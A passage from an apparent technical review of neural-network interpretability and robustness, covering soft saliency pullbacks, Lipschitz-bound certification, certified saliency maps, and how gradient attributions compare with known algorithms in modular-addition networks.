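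Golden considers this evidence that the matrices capture real semantic representations. It does show that they can influence the model's text, but the published examples cover one concept and one prompt for each of three models, and Golden calls them pilot results. The artificial matrices M_i, built for the same layer, would also push that layer's activation towards the activation for "The Golden Gate". A more informative test would compare Golden's matrices with ordinary steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activation.

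*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) tests how well a linear surrogate predicts the changes in output when vectors are added to each layer of GPT-2-large, an older language model. On tasks such as detecting toxic or ironic text, a surrogate with only 32 dimensions almost perfectly matched how sensitive the output was to changes at each layer. Predicting these changes accurately is better evidence about how the model responds than exactly reconstructing a single output, although the evidence applies only within a given context.

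### Excitation pullbacks for image networks

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, also leave the slopes of the gates out of the backward pass. They call the resulting map a pullback, because it carries an output direction back to the input. In a ReLU network this is the same as the gradient, since a ReLU's gate is always 0 or 1 and its slope is zero almost everywhere. They therefore soften the gates as well, but only in the backward pass. If z is the number entering a ReLU, the usual gate of 0 or 1 becomes

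sigmoid(z/τ)

The temperature τ determines how gradual the change is. Satkiewicz first called the result an excitation pullback, and the paper now calls it a soft pullback.

In the two-unit network at (1, 1), the hidden units receive 2 and 1. With τ = 0.6, their gates are 0.966 and 0.841, so each input scores 0.966 - 0.841 = 0.12 instead of 0. If the second output weight is -3 instead of -1, the score becomes -1.56. Guided Backpropagation, which also alters the backward pass, gives the same score for both weights.

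The justification resembles the one Dombrowski and colleagues gave for softplus. A soft gate approximates the average slope over small variations in z, so one backward pass can replace the many that SmoothGrad needs. To extend this to a whole network, Satkiewicz and colleagues assume that the units vary independently, which is unlikely for units that respond to the same part of a picture.

When Satkiewicz presented the idea online, one reader objected that the sharp pictures were weaker evidence than they looked, since saliency maps had produced convincing but misleading pictures before. The reader also asked what it meant for a ReLU network to learn an "implicit linear model", because a linear model cannot do what deep networks do. Satkiewicz replied that the model is linear only after a fixed transformation of the input, as in kernel regression. The hypothesis is that the network approximates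 such a model during training, and that pullbacks show its decision boundary more clearly than noisy gradients do. Satkiewicz added that five small steps along the pullback were enough to give a photograph recognisable features of a chosen class.

This answers the question about linearity, but the argument for faithfulness depends on an unproven hypothesis, and people again have to judge the altered photographs by eye. The paper's numerical tests are more useful. For a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the gradient with the soft pullback reduced infidelity from 83.3 to 6.0. It also reduced the largest change in the map under small changes to the image, from 0.95 to 0.12. Across three networks, four ways of using the gradient and five measures, pullbacks did better in 46 of 60 comparisons and worse in seven, with seven inconclusive.

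One of the three networks was a vision transformer, whose pullbacks leave out the slopes of attention and normalisation, as Golden's matrices do. The pullback reduced infidelity from 8.9 to 6.3 in this network, which suggests that this kind of map can predict the effect of some larger changes better than the gradient can. The pullback did better in 13 of 20 comparisons and worse in five, a less consistent advantage than in the other networks.

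## Lipschitz bounds on how far a prediction can change

Proofs that no small change to an input can alter a decision usually rely on a Lipschitz constant. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes this constant as a measure of how sensitive a network's outputs are, in the worst case, to small changes in its inputs. The sampling test of Bilodeau and colleagues also required a Lipschitz constant.

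The Lipschitz constant of a function f on a region is the smallest number L for which

‖f(a) - f(b)‖ ≤ L × ‖a - b‖

holds for every pair of inputs a and b in the region. The constant is global if the region contains all possible inputs, and local if it contains only some of them, such as those within a certain distance of one photograph. A local constant can never exceed the global one. Unless stated otherwise, ‖a - b‖ is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

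For a network with one output, the Lipschitz constant on a ball around an input equals the maximum length of the gradient in that ball. The two-unit network has gradient (1, 1) where x1 + x2 is between 0 and 1, and (0, 0) on either side. The length of (1, 1) is √2, so the global Lipschitz constant is about 1.41.

### From a constant to a certified radius

Suppose the two-unit network's prediction is "yes" whenever its output is above 0.5. At (1, 1) the output is 1, so it would have to fall by 0.5 to change the prediction. With a Lipschitz constant of 1.41, the output cannot fall that far within a distance of 0.5/1.41 = 0.354, which is called the certified radius.

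A classifier with many classes needs one more step. Let m be the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. If the list of logits moves by a distance D, the gap can shrink by at most √2 × D, which happens when the top logit falls by D/√2 and its rival rises by the same amount. An input change of length r moves the logits by at most L × r, so the predicted class cannot change as long as

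r < m / (√2 × L)

A small constant alone does not make a network robust. Dividing the two-unit network's output and threshold by 10 would reduce the constant to 0.141 and the gap to 0.05, leaving the certified radius at 0.354.

### Bounds that hold for all inputs

A ReLU network is a chain of matrix multiplications once its pattern of active and inactive units is fixed. Pintore and Després (2024) explain in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that one could bound the Lipschitz constant by trying every pattern, but the number of patterns doubles with each unit. The two-unit network has four patterns, and a network with 40 hidden units has about a trillion.

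Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, cite a 2018 proof by Virmaux and Scaman that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute it for all networks in time polynomial in their size, so researchers usually look for an upper bound. An upper bound is safe because overestimating L only makes the certified radius smaller than it could be.

The upper bound that takes the least computation is the product of the layers' spectral norms. A matrix's spectral norm is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. In the two-unit network, the hidden layer's matrix has a norm of 2 and the output layer's has a norm of 1.41. Their product is 2.83, twice the true constant, and it gives a certified radius of only 0.177.

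The product is too large because it combines the layers' worst cases, which cannot occur together. The hidden layer has its greatest effect when both units rise equally, but the output layer subtracts one unit from the other, so it is most sensitive when they move in opposite directions. In deep networks, this excess multiplies from layer to layer.

Combettes and Pesquet found a tighter bound by writing each ReLU's slope, which is 0 or 1, as (1 + z)/2, where z is -1 or 1. For one hidden layer with weights W1 and output weights W2, expanding the product gives

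L ≤ (‖W2 W1‖ + ‖W2‖ × ‖W1‖) / 2

W2 W1 is zero in the two-unit network because the two units' weights cancel. The bound is therefore (0 + 2.83)/2 = 1.41, which is exact. With more layers, the formula has a term for every way of splitting the chain of matrices, and the number of terms doubles with each hidden layer.

Semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation over matrices, avoids listing patterns or terms. It uses the fact that a ReLU's output never moves against its input and never moves further than its input. In the two-unit network, let the sum x1 + x2 change by d, and let the values of the hidden units change by a and b as a result. Then a² ≤ a × d and b² ≤ b × d. The output changes by a - b, and

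(a - b)² = 2(a² + b²) - (a + b)² ≤ 2(a + b)d - (a + b)² ≤ d²

The last step holds because (a + b - d)² cannot be negative. Since d is at most √2 times the distance the input moves, the constant is at most √2, or about 1.41, and this bound is again exact.

LipSDP, the standard program of this kind, finds such arguments automatically. It assigns a multiplier to each unit's inequality and searches for the multipliers that give the smallest provable bound. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests on random networks with 60 units per layer, LipSDP took 4 seconds for five layers and 417 seconds for 25 layers.

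### Bounds for a region around one input

A global Lipschitz constant has to cover the steepest part of the network, even if that part is far from the input in question. Near (1, 1), both hidden units of the two-unit network are active and their slopes cancel, so the local constant is 0. It stays 0 until x1 + x2 falls to 1, which first happens at a distance of 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 from (1, 1). The output does not change inside any smaller ball around (1, 1), so the certified radius is just under 0.707.

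| Limit on the two-unit network | Constant | Certified radius at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 2.83 | 0.177 |
| True global constant | 1.41 | 0.354 |
| Local constant, ball of radius just under 0.707 | 0 | just under 0.707 |

The nearest input that changes the answer is (0.25, 0.25), at a distance of 1.061, so even the best of these radii is too small. Enlarging the ball alone doesn't help, because it then includes part of the slope and the constant returns to 1.41. Combining the two constants gives the true distance. The output stays at 1 for the first 0.707 and must then fall by 0.5 at a rate of at most 1.41, which takes at least another 0.354, for a total of 1.061.

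Bound propagation can find local Lipschitz constants in larger networks. It first calculates the range of values that can enter each unit over the region. A ReLU has a slope of 1 if its input is always positive and 0 if its input is always negative. If the input can take either sign, the slope could be 0 or 1. The method then works backwards through the network to bound the overall gradient.

If each input of the two-unit network can move by up to 0.4 from (1, 1), the second unit receives between 0.2 and 1.8, so it stays active and the two units' slopes cancel, giving a gradient of 0. If each input can move by up to 0.6, the second unit receives between -0.2 and 2.2, so its slope is uncertain and the gradient for each input could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

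*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tightened the backward step. Suppose the gradient arriving at an uncertain ReLU lies between -1.5 and 1.5. An older method, RecurJac, allows any result in that range. Shi and colleagues limit the result with sloping lines instead, so a gradient of -1.5 can no longer produce a result above 0. If time allows, their program also splits an uncertain unit into two cases, active and inactive, bounds each and keeps the larger bound. Each case is easier to bound because fewer slopes are uncertain.

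Integer programming can find the exact local constant, but only for very small networks. It represents each unit's state as a variable that is 0 or 1, and a solver searches for the steepest combination of states that some input in the region can produce. The table shows Shi and colleagues' results for small fully connected networks with 16 inputs. Distance means the largest change in any single number, and the solvers had 1,000 seconds.

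| Method | 32 units per layer | 64 units | 128 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 24.31 | 33.02 | 49.39 |
| LipSDP | 21.49 | 27.27 | no result in time |
| Bound propagation | 12.28 | 17.45 | 35.66 |
| Integer programming | 12.13 (exact) | 102.64 (stopped early) | 456.89 (stopped early) |

Bound propagation took 7 seconds to come within about 1% of the exact value for the smallest network. The integer solver ran out of time on the larger networks, and its unfinished bounds were worse than the simple product. The comparison is unfair to LipSDP, which works with Euclidean distance, because Shi and colleagues had to multiply its results by √16 = 4 to convert them.

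On a six-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, bound propagation reduced the average Lipschitz bound from 365 million to about 1 million in 30 seconds. The reduced bound is still too large to certify a prediction against any visible change to an image.

### Sampled estimates

Measuring the gradient at many nearby inputs is much easier than proving a bound, but it can underestimate the maximum slope. The true maximum is at least as large as any slope measured, and may be larger if the steepest point was not sampled. A certified radius calculated from an underestimate could be too large and include inputs where the prediction changes.

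CLEVER, a robustness score introduced in 2018, tries to correct for this. It samples random points around an input, records the largest gradient lengths and uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate how large they could get. The result is still an estimate, not a guaranteed bound. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* that searching for the steepest input by gradient ascent is easy but also provides no guarantee.

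Sampling can fail even on the two-unit network. Within a distance of 0.75 from (1, 1), the sloping part takes up only 0.8% of the area, so 100 random points have a 44% chance of all missing it. Every measured slope would then be 0, although the true local Lipschitz constant is 1.41.

Sampled slopes are useful for checking a proved bound. If the two agree, both must be exact.

### ECLipsE-Gen-Local

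The method of Xu and Sivaranjani combines semidefinite programming with information about the region. LipSDP allows every ReLU a slope anywhere between 0 and 1. ECLipsE-Gen-Local narrows this range for each unit and replaces the single large program with a series of small ones:

1. Run the network on the input at the centre of the region and record the number entering each unit of the next layer.
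2. Multiply the radius of the region by a Lipschitz bound for that number, to find how far it could move.
3. Work out which slopes the unit could have within that range.
4. Solve a small semidefinite program that involves only the weights of two neighbouring layers, and pass a matrix summarising the result to the next layer.
5. Repeat until the last layer, where the matrix gives the bound for the whole network.

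In the two-unit network at (1, 1), the hidden units receive 2 and 1, and each of these values has a Lipschitz constant of 1.41. Within a radius of 0.7 they can change by at most 0.99, so both stay positive and both slopes are 1. The hidden layer is therefore linear throughout the region, and multiplying its weights by the output weights gives a local constant of 0. Within a radius of 0.75 the values can change by up to 1.06, so the second unit might switch off.

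The method has three versions. "Acc" chooses a separate multiplier for each unit, "Fast" chooses one per layer, and "CF" replaces the small programs with a formula. The next table gives their results for a random ReLU network with 20 layers of 40 units, in a region of radius 1. The first two bounds are global.

| Method | Upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 5,187 | negligible |
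| LipSDP, one multiplier per unit | 3.19 | 51 seconds |
| Acc | 0.17 | 32 seconds |
| Fast | 9.75 | 18 seconds |
| CF | 42.8 | 0.3 seconds |

This network is a favourable case for Acc. Xu and Sivaranjani tested 20 small networks, and in 11 of them Acc's local bound was higher than LipSDP's global bound. A true local constant cannot exceed the global one, so Acc's bounds were loose in those 11 cases, because it fixes each layer's multipliers before dealing with the later layers.

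The largest gains were in networks that were almost flat in the region. For one with 40 layers of 100 units, Acc's bound was 0.00005, about 8.6 million times lower than the bound from a version of LipSDP that splits the network into pieces to save time. For one with 60 layers of the same width, Acc's bound was slightly higher than the split version's, at 6,496 against 5,743.

Acc's bound can become much tighter as the region shrinks. Xu and Sivaranjani tested it on a network with 30 layers of 128 units, whose layer norms have a product of 31 billion. The bound was 938,200 for a radius of 1 and 84,710 for 1/5, then dropped to 0.009 for 1/25. At a radius of 1/3125 it was 0.00154, the same as the length of the gradient at the centre, so it was exact to the precision reported.

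They also certified 20 handwritten digits from MNIST. The network had three hidden layers of 128 units and was trained with a penalty on large gradients. For one of these images, the gap between the top two logits was about 1.47. The certified radius is the smaller of the radius from the formula and the radius of the region, because the bound on L does not apply outside the region.

| Region in which the bound holds | Bound on L | m / (√2 × L) | Certified radius |
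|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere (product of layer norms) | 236.4 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| Radius 1/2 | 60.0 | 0.0174 | 0.0174 |
| Radius 1/32 | 49.4 | 0.0211 | 0.0211 |
| Radius 1/64 | 33.6 | 0.0310 | 0.0156 |
| Radius 1/256 | 6.0 | 0.1735 | 0.0039 |

The best choice for this image is a region of radius 1/32. Taking the best region for each of the 20 images gives an average certified radius of 0.0122, about six times the 0.0020 from the product of norms.

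These radii are probably still far too small. When Xu and Sivaranjani attacked the same network with changes of up to 0.5, about 40 times the average certified radius, only 4.25% of the test images failed. The figure was already 1.87% for changes of 1/256, so the 4.25% may include images that the network got wrong before any change. The result suggests that most of the difference comes from loose bounds, though it doesn't prove that the other images are safe, because an attack can miss a successful change.

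### Training networks to have small constants

Developers can also train a network to have a small bound. One early approach used orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of a vector, so that each layer has a constant of exactly 1. Such a network is called 1-Lipschitz, and its certified radius is m/√2. According to Huang and colleagues, this can restrict a network too much, and even looser limits on the product of norms tend to lower ordinary accuracy.

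Huang and colleagues therefore trained with a local bound, L. For each training image, they identified the ReLUs that stay inactive for all changes up to a radius ε. These units cannot affect the output in that region, so they deleted the corresponding rows and columns from the weight matrices before multiplying the norms to get L. They then computed the training loss from worst-case logits, adding √2 × ε × L to the logit of every wrong class. This trains the network to give the correct class a logit that exceeds the others by at least that margin.

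They also gave each ReLU an upper limit, which the network learns during training. A unit above its limit is constant, just like one below zero, so the program can delete it as well. The two-unit network applies this capped ReLU to x1 + x2, with a limit of 1. Its output is flat around (1, 1), which makes the gradient map useless there but also makes the certified radius large.

Huang and colleagues could remove more than 45% of the rows and columns. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly at every point within a given radius of the image. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 36/255, or 0.141, certified accuracy was 54.3% with the limited ReLUs and 60.7% with a limited version of MaxMin, an activation function that sorts pairs of values instead of setting negative values to zero. In 2021 this was better than earlier methods that used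 Lipschitz bounds.

### Transformers

Standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant, because its slope is unbounded. Suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional embeddings x1 = 0, x2 = R and x3 = -R. In the simplest form of attention, the score between two tokens is the product of their embeddings. The output for the first token is then the average of the three embeddings, weighted by the softmax of its scores.

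All three scores are 0, so each token gets a weight of 1/3 and the output is 0. If x1 rises slightly, the weight on R rises and the weight on -R falls, both in proportion to R. The embeddings that these weights multiply are also proportional to R. The slope of the output with respect to x1 is therefore

1/3 + (2/3) × R²

The slope is 67 when R is 10 and 6,667 when R is 100, so no single number bounds it for all inputs. If the attention weights were frozen, as in Golden's matrices, the slope would be 1/3 for every R.

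Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are limited in size. Normalisation before each attention layer limits their size, but its own output can change very sharply with its input, because it divides by the spread of the numbers it receives, which may be close to zero. Luo reviews ways of redesigning transformers to give them a finite constant.

A more basic problem is that a certificate for a language model may cover no prompt except the original. The vocabulary is fixed, so a ball around one token's embedding may contain no other token's embedding.

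### Bounds on the saliency map

Making a network 1-Lipschitz does not guarantee stable saliency maps, so a certified decision can still have an unstable explanation. For example, the function that returns the larger of two inputs has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its gradient can switch abruptly from one input to the other. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) also switches, from attributions of (0.51, 0) at the point (0.51, 0.50) to (0, 0.51) at (0.50, 0.51).

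Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and The Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, prove a bound on Integrated Gradients that does use the network's own constant. If the network has a constant of L for a certain share of nearby pairs of inputs, then for at least that share the two maps differ by at most λ times the distance between the inputs, where

λ = 3 × L × √n × (largest distance between two inputs) / (smallest distance between two inputs)

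and n is the number of input features. The last factor makes this a weak guarantee. If inputs can be arbitrarily close together, the smallest distance is zero and λ is infinite. In the example above, the map changes by 51 times the distance between the two inputs, and this ratio grows without limit as they approach each other.

Simpson and colleagues cite experiments in which lowering a classifier's Lipschitz constant made its explanations more stable. They also cite a stronger theoretical result, that Integrated Gradients has a Lipschitz constant if the gradient does. The gradient meets this condition only if the network's curvature is limited, and Dombrowski and colleagues also limit curvature to defend against manipulated saliency maps.

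Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, instead certify the map directly. A class activation map, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, adds up the last convolutional layer's feature maps using the weights of the final layer. Their algorithm, CORGI, proves that the k highest-scoring cells of the map stay the same when no pixel changes by more than δ. It uses bound propagation to compute a lower and upper bound on each cell's value. If every top cell's lower bound is at least as high as every other cell's upper bound, the top k cannot change. The algorithm then searches for the largest δ that passes this test.

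Gu and colleagues tested CORGI on a small network that recognises traffic signs, whose maps have 24 by 24 cells. For a "no entry" sign, CORGI certified that the top 15 cells would stay the same under changes of up to 0.0009. An attack with changes of 0.002 replaced one of these cells, and one with changes of 0.07 replaced twelve. For two types of sign, with 100 images each, the smallest successful attacks were typically 4.7 and 5.0 times the certified size, so the true limit lies between these two sizes.

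If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0009 is less than a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so no other 8-bit image would fall within the certified range. CORGI also takes about a minute per image and works well only on small networks. Gu and colleagues found that the certified range for the map was almost always smaller than the one for the predicted class.

They also derive a version that uses Lipschitz constants. For each pair of a top cell and another cell, it divides the difference between their values by the Lipschitz constant of that difference. The smallest quotient is the certified radius. They did not test this version because the existing methods for estimating the constants were too loose or too slow.

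As in other tests of stability, a map that ignores the network altogether would pass, here at any radius.

### The choice of distance and the role of each feature

A certified radius depends on how distance is measured. At (1, 1) in the two-unit network, the nearest input that changes the answer is 1.061 away in Euclidean distance, but only 0.75 away if distance means the largest change in either input. The difference is much greater for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so changing each by one brightness level moves the image by √3072, or about 55 levels, in Euclidean distance. This change is invisible, but it falls outside the radius of 36/255 (36 levels) that Huang and colleagues used, while a change of 35 levels to a single number falls within it.

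Neither distance matches what people consider a small change. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change most of its numbers considerably. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and one of the 64-by-64-pixel trigger patches of Casper and colleagues changes each colour value it covers by 0.5, the image moves a Euclidean distance of about 55. That is nearly 400 times the radius of 0.141, so a network could have a planted trigger and still have excellent certificates.

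The radius also does not show which features the network relied on. The skin-cancer classifier might have had a large certified radius on every photograph containing a ruler, and the radius would not have revealed that the diagnosis depended on the ruler. A certificate does not show that the prediction is correct either, since a wrong prediction can be just as stable.

Bound propagation computes limits on the slope for each feature separately, and these can be more informative than the final Lipschitz bound. Shi and colleagues applied them to a network that predicts whether a person has a high income, varying one feature over its full range in the data while keeping the others fixed. If the slope was provably positive throughout, raising that feature would always raise the predicted chance of a high income. They proved this for working hours in 98 of 100 cases, for years of education in 58,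 for age in 40 and for capital gains in 5. Some proofs may have failed only because the bounds were too loose.

This answers a kind of question that, by the impossibility theorem, SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot. An applicant who knows that the slope for income is positive over a certain range can rely on the prediction rising with income within that range, provided that nothing else on the form changes.

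## A modular addition network whose algorithm is known from its weights

Researchers have worked out from the weights how a few small networks compute their answers, so they can compare local explanations with the known algorithms. The best-studied example is a network that does modular addition, where sums wrap around at a number p as hours do on a clock. If p is 12, then 10 + 3 = 1.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gives a formula for weights that solve this task in a network with one hidden layer:

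f(x) = W2 (W1 x)²

The input x has 2p entries. The first p encode the first number, a, with a 1 at position a and zeros elsewhere, and the last p encode the second number, b, in the same way. Each hidden unit therefore adds two weights, one for a and one for b. It then squares the sum instead of applying a ReLU. The network has no biases, and it outputs one logit for each possible answer q.

### Waves that cancel except at the right answer

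The weights of each hidden unit follow cosine waves. For unit k, with ω = 2πk/p, they are:

- cos(ωa + φ1) for the first number
- cos(ωb + φ2) for the second number
- cos(ωq + φ3) for the connection to answer q

The phases φ1 and φ2 shift the waves sideways and are random for each unit, but φ3 must equal φ1 + φ2. The network then adds in four steps:

1. Each unit adds its two input weights, cos(ωa + φ1) + cos(ωb + φ2).
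2. It squares the total. This produces the square of each wave and twice their product, which equals cos(ω(a + b) + φ1 + φ2) + cos(ω(a - b) + φ1 - φ2). The first of these terms depends on the sum a + b.
3. The output layer multiplies everything by cos(ωq + φ3). Because φ3 = φ1 + φ2, the phases cancel in one of the resulting terms, leaving ½ cos(ω(a + b - q)).
4. The output layer adds up all N units. If q is the right answer, this term is ½ for every unit and the total is N/2. For any other q, the waves of different frequencies cancel. The remaining terms all keep a random phase, so they mostly cancel whatever q is.

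One frequency is not enough to distinguish the right answer clearly. With p = 29, the slowest wave is 1 at the right answer and only slightly lower, 0.977, at the next number. Adding the waves of all 29 frequencies gives 29 at the right answer and exactly 0 everywhere else.

With 512 hidden units, the correct answer has a logit of about 256 before scaling, while the leftover terms typically add up to about √512, or 23. The logit grows faster with width than the leftover terms do, so wider networks are more accurate. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports more than 99.8% accuracy for this construction with 512 units.

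### Whether trained networks use the formula

Gromov also trained such networks from random weights. They soon got every training example right but failed on other pairs of numbers until much later, when their accuracy on those pairs rose suddenly, a pattern called "grokking". After that, their weights were close to cosine waves, and φ1 + φ2 - φ3 was close to zero for most units. The trained networks reached full accuracy at a smaller width than the hand-built one because training can adjust the phases so that they cancel better than random phases do.

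Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that weights with roughly one frequency per unit do not establish which algorithm a network uses. The matching phases are additional evidence, but Gromov also found some noise in the trained weights. The algorithm is therefore certain for the hand-built network but only well supported for the trained ones. The algorithm a network learns also depends on its activation function. According to *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, networks with ReLUs tend to learn square waves in the first layer instead of cosines.

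### Saliency scores for the addition network

The scores in this part are calculations from Gromov's formulas, ignoring the small leftover terms, and not measurements on a trained network.

The slope of the logit for q with respect to position n of the first number is

∂f_q/∂x_n = 2 × Σ_k (weight from unit k to q) × (value entering unit k) × (weight of unit k for n)

Multiplying out the waves leaves only one term without a random phase, ¼ cos(ω(n + b - q)). The slope for the first number is therefore N/2 at position n = q - b and about zero elsewhere. The slope for the second number is N/2 at position q - a.

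The function is quadratic, so its slopes grow linearly from zero along the line from an all-zero baseline to the input, and they average half their final value. For the right answer, Integrated Gradients therefore assigns N/4, half the logit, to each of a and b. Gradient times input assigns N/2 to each, so its scores add up to twice the logit.

The equal split is correct. Removing either number reduces the logit to about zero, so the network needs both. But the split is the same for every pair of numbers and doesn't show how the network adds them. A network that multiplied a by b, or looked up the answer in a random table, could produce exactly the same attribution scores.

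The raw gradient contains more information. The table shows where it peaks for a = 5 and b = 9 with p = 29.

| Answer q | Peak for the first number | Peak for the second number |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (correct) | 5 | 9 |
| 20 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 | 23 | 27 |

Each peak marks a replacement that would make q correct. When q is 20, for example, the replacements give 11 + 9 and 5 + 15. For wrong answers, the peaks are at numbers absent from the input, where x is zero. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients multiply by x, so they erase these peaks. In the raw maps for all 29 answers, the peak for the first number is always at q - b, so someone who compared them could infer that the network adds.

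This shows what function the network computes, but not the waves it uses to compute it. Running the network on all 841 pairs would show the function more easily.

The gradient also correctly predicts the effect of replacing one number, but not of replacing both. Replacing 5 with 11 raises the logit for 20 by N/2, as the gradient predicts. If 9 is also replaced with 15, the gradient predicts a rise of N, but the logit for 20 stays near zero because 11 + 15 = 26.

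### Two algorithms with the same attributions

Networks can add in more than one way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. Both learned to represent each number as points on circles, like the hours on a clock face, but they combined the points differently:

- The **Clock** algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, multiplies coordinates to add the two angles. The logit for answer c is cos(ω(a + b - c)).
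- The **Pizza** algorithm finds the midpoint between the two points and works out which "slice" of the circle it lies in. The logit is |cos(ω(a - b)/2)| × cos(ω(a + b - c)).

The extra factor in the Pizza logit is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is near the centre, so it is hard to determine which slice it is in.

By these formulas, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives each number half the right answer's logit in both algorithms, so it cannot distinguish the algorithms, but the gradient can. In the Pizza algorithm, only the sum of the two points matters, so the gradients for the two points are identical. In the Clock algorithm, the gradient for a's point is the point for c - b, and the gradient for b's point is the point for c - a.

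Zhong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of the two gradients for 100 random combinations of inputs and answers. It averaged 99.37% in the network without learned attention and 33.36% in the standard transformer. The pure Clock formula would give an average of zero, so the standard transformer probably does not follow it exactly.

Similar gradients can rule out the Clock algorithm, but they don't establish that a network uses the Pizza algorithm, because any network that begins by adding the two points has identical gradients with respect to both. Zhong and colleagues therefore relied more on whether the correct answer's logit depended on a - b, as the Pizza formula predicts. They also had to know the candidate algorithms before they could interpret either measure.

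*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two are versions of a single algorithm. In both, each group of units responds to sums spaced at roughly regular intervals, and combining several groups singles out one answer. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. The number of distinct algorithms therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

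### Kernel eigenvectors as features

The tangent kernel can also be compared with the known algorithm. Gromov notes that infinitely wide networks with a fixed kernel do not grok modular tasks, so the kernel before training cannot explain the trained network's success. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) instead computed the kernel from the final weights of a network with Gromov's architecture, p = 29 and 512 hidden units.

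The kernel's values for all pairs of inputs form a square matrix. An eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern over the inputs that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. If the network's errors follow such a pattern, a small training step changes the outputs in the same pattern, by an amount proportional to the eigenvalue. Patterns with large eigenvalues are therefore the easiest for the network to learn.

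Lin found two blocks of 56 eigenvectors, each followed by a sharp drop in the eigenvalues. The first block matched the waves in a and in b, and the second matched the waves in a + b and in a - b. There are 14 distinct frequencies when p = 29, each with a cosine and a sine, so each of these four families of waves has 28 members. Lin measured the overlap between a block and a family on a scale where 28 means the block contains the whole family. The reported overlaps include 27.54 and 26.53, while 56 random patterns over the 841 possible inputs would have an overlap of about 1.9.

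The first block is already present before training. Lin explains this from the first layer's kernel, whose formula contains the factor x · x', the count of numbers that two inputs have in common. With random weights, the kernel is on average proportional to (x · x')², which is 4 for identical inputs, 1 for inputs that share one number and 0 for the rest. The matrix of these values has 56 eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of 31, all of them patterns in a alone or b alone. One constant pattern has an eigenvalue of 60, and the other 784 eigenvectors have an eigenvalue of 2. The first block therefore comes from how the inputs are encoded, and it would fail a randomisation test.

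The second block is more informative because it appears only when the network groks. But the overlaps do not show that the network uses waves. A pattern that depends only on a has 29 values, and any such pattern whose values average zero can be built from 28 independent patterns of this kind. The 28 waves are one such set, but many others would give the same overlap. The same is true of patterns in a + b. The second block therefore shows that the kernel has become sensitive to the sum, as expected of a network that adds correctly.

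Lin's results for a transformer avoid this problem because that network uses only a few of the possible frequencies. In the main run it used two, so there are four sum waves at those frequencies. The top five eigenvectors for the final layer had an overlap of 3.97 with these waves, out of a maximum of 4. In four other runs, the overlap ranged from 55% to 99% of the maximum, with the lowest in a run that reached only 67% accuracy on new pairs.

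Lin also tested Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, on 1,024 passages from simple children's stories. Lin looked for eigenvectors that could predict whether the model's next word would be a noun, a plural, a past-tense verb and so on. The score was the probability that the eigenvector ranks a random example with the feature above one without it, so chance is 0.5. The best eigenvector scored 0.994 for nouns and 0.799 for plurals. It scored higher than the best direction from principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in the model's activations, on 13 of 14 features. With three other random selections of passages, it scored higher in 36 of 41 comparisons.

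All of this evidence is correlational, as Lin acknowledges. Nobody has yet shown that changing a network along these eigenvectors changes its behaviour in the expected way.

### Proving accuracy from the weights

If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove that it works without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on a simpler task called Max-of-K. A transformer with one attention layer and no other hidden layer reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. They trained it from 151 random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

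The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates.

Each proof consists of a program that computes a lower bound on accuracy from the weights and a mathematical argument that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and measured the length of each by the number of arithmetic operations in its program. The table gives some of the averages over the 151 networks.

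| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check two at a time, without separating out averages | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain extreme inputs that contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs that mix them.

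Checking two numbers at a time requires combining worst cases that may not occur together. Suppose one part of the network contributes y to a logit and another contributes -y, where y lies between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0, but the separate minimums are 0 and -10, so the lower bound on the sum is -10. Moving the shared average from one part to the other before taking the minimums avoids much of this error, which is why the third strategy does much better than the fourth.

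### Short proofs and understanding

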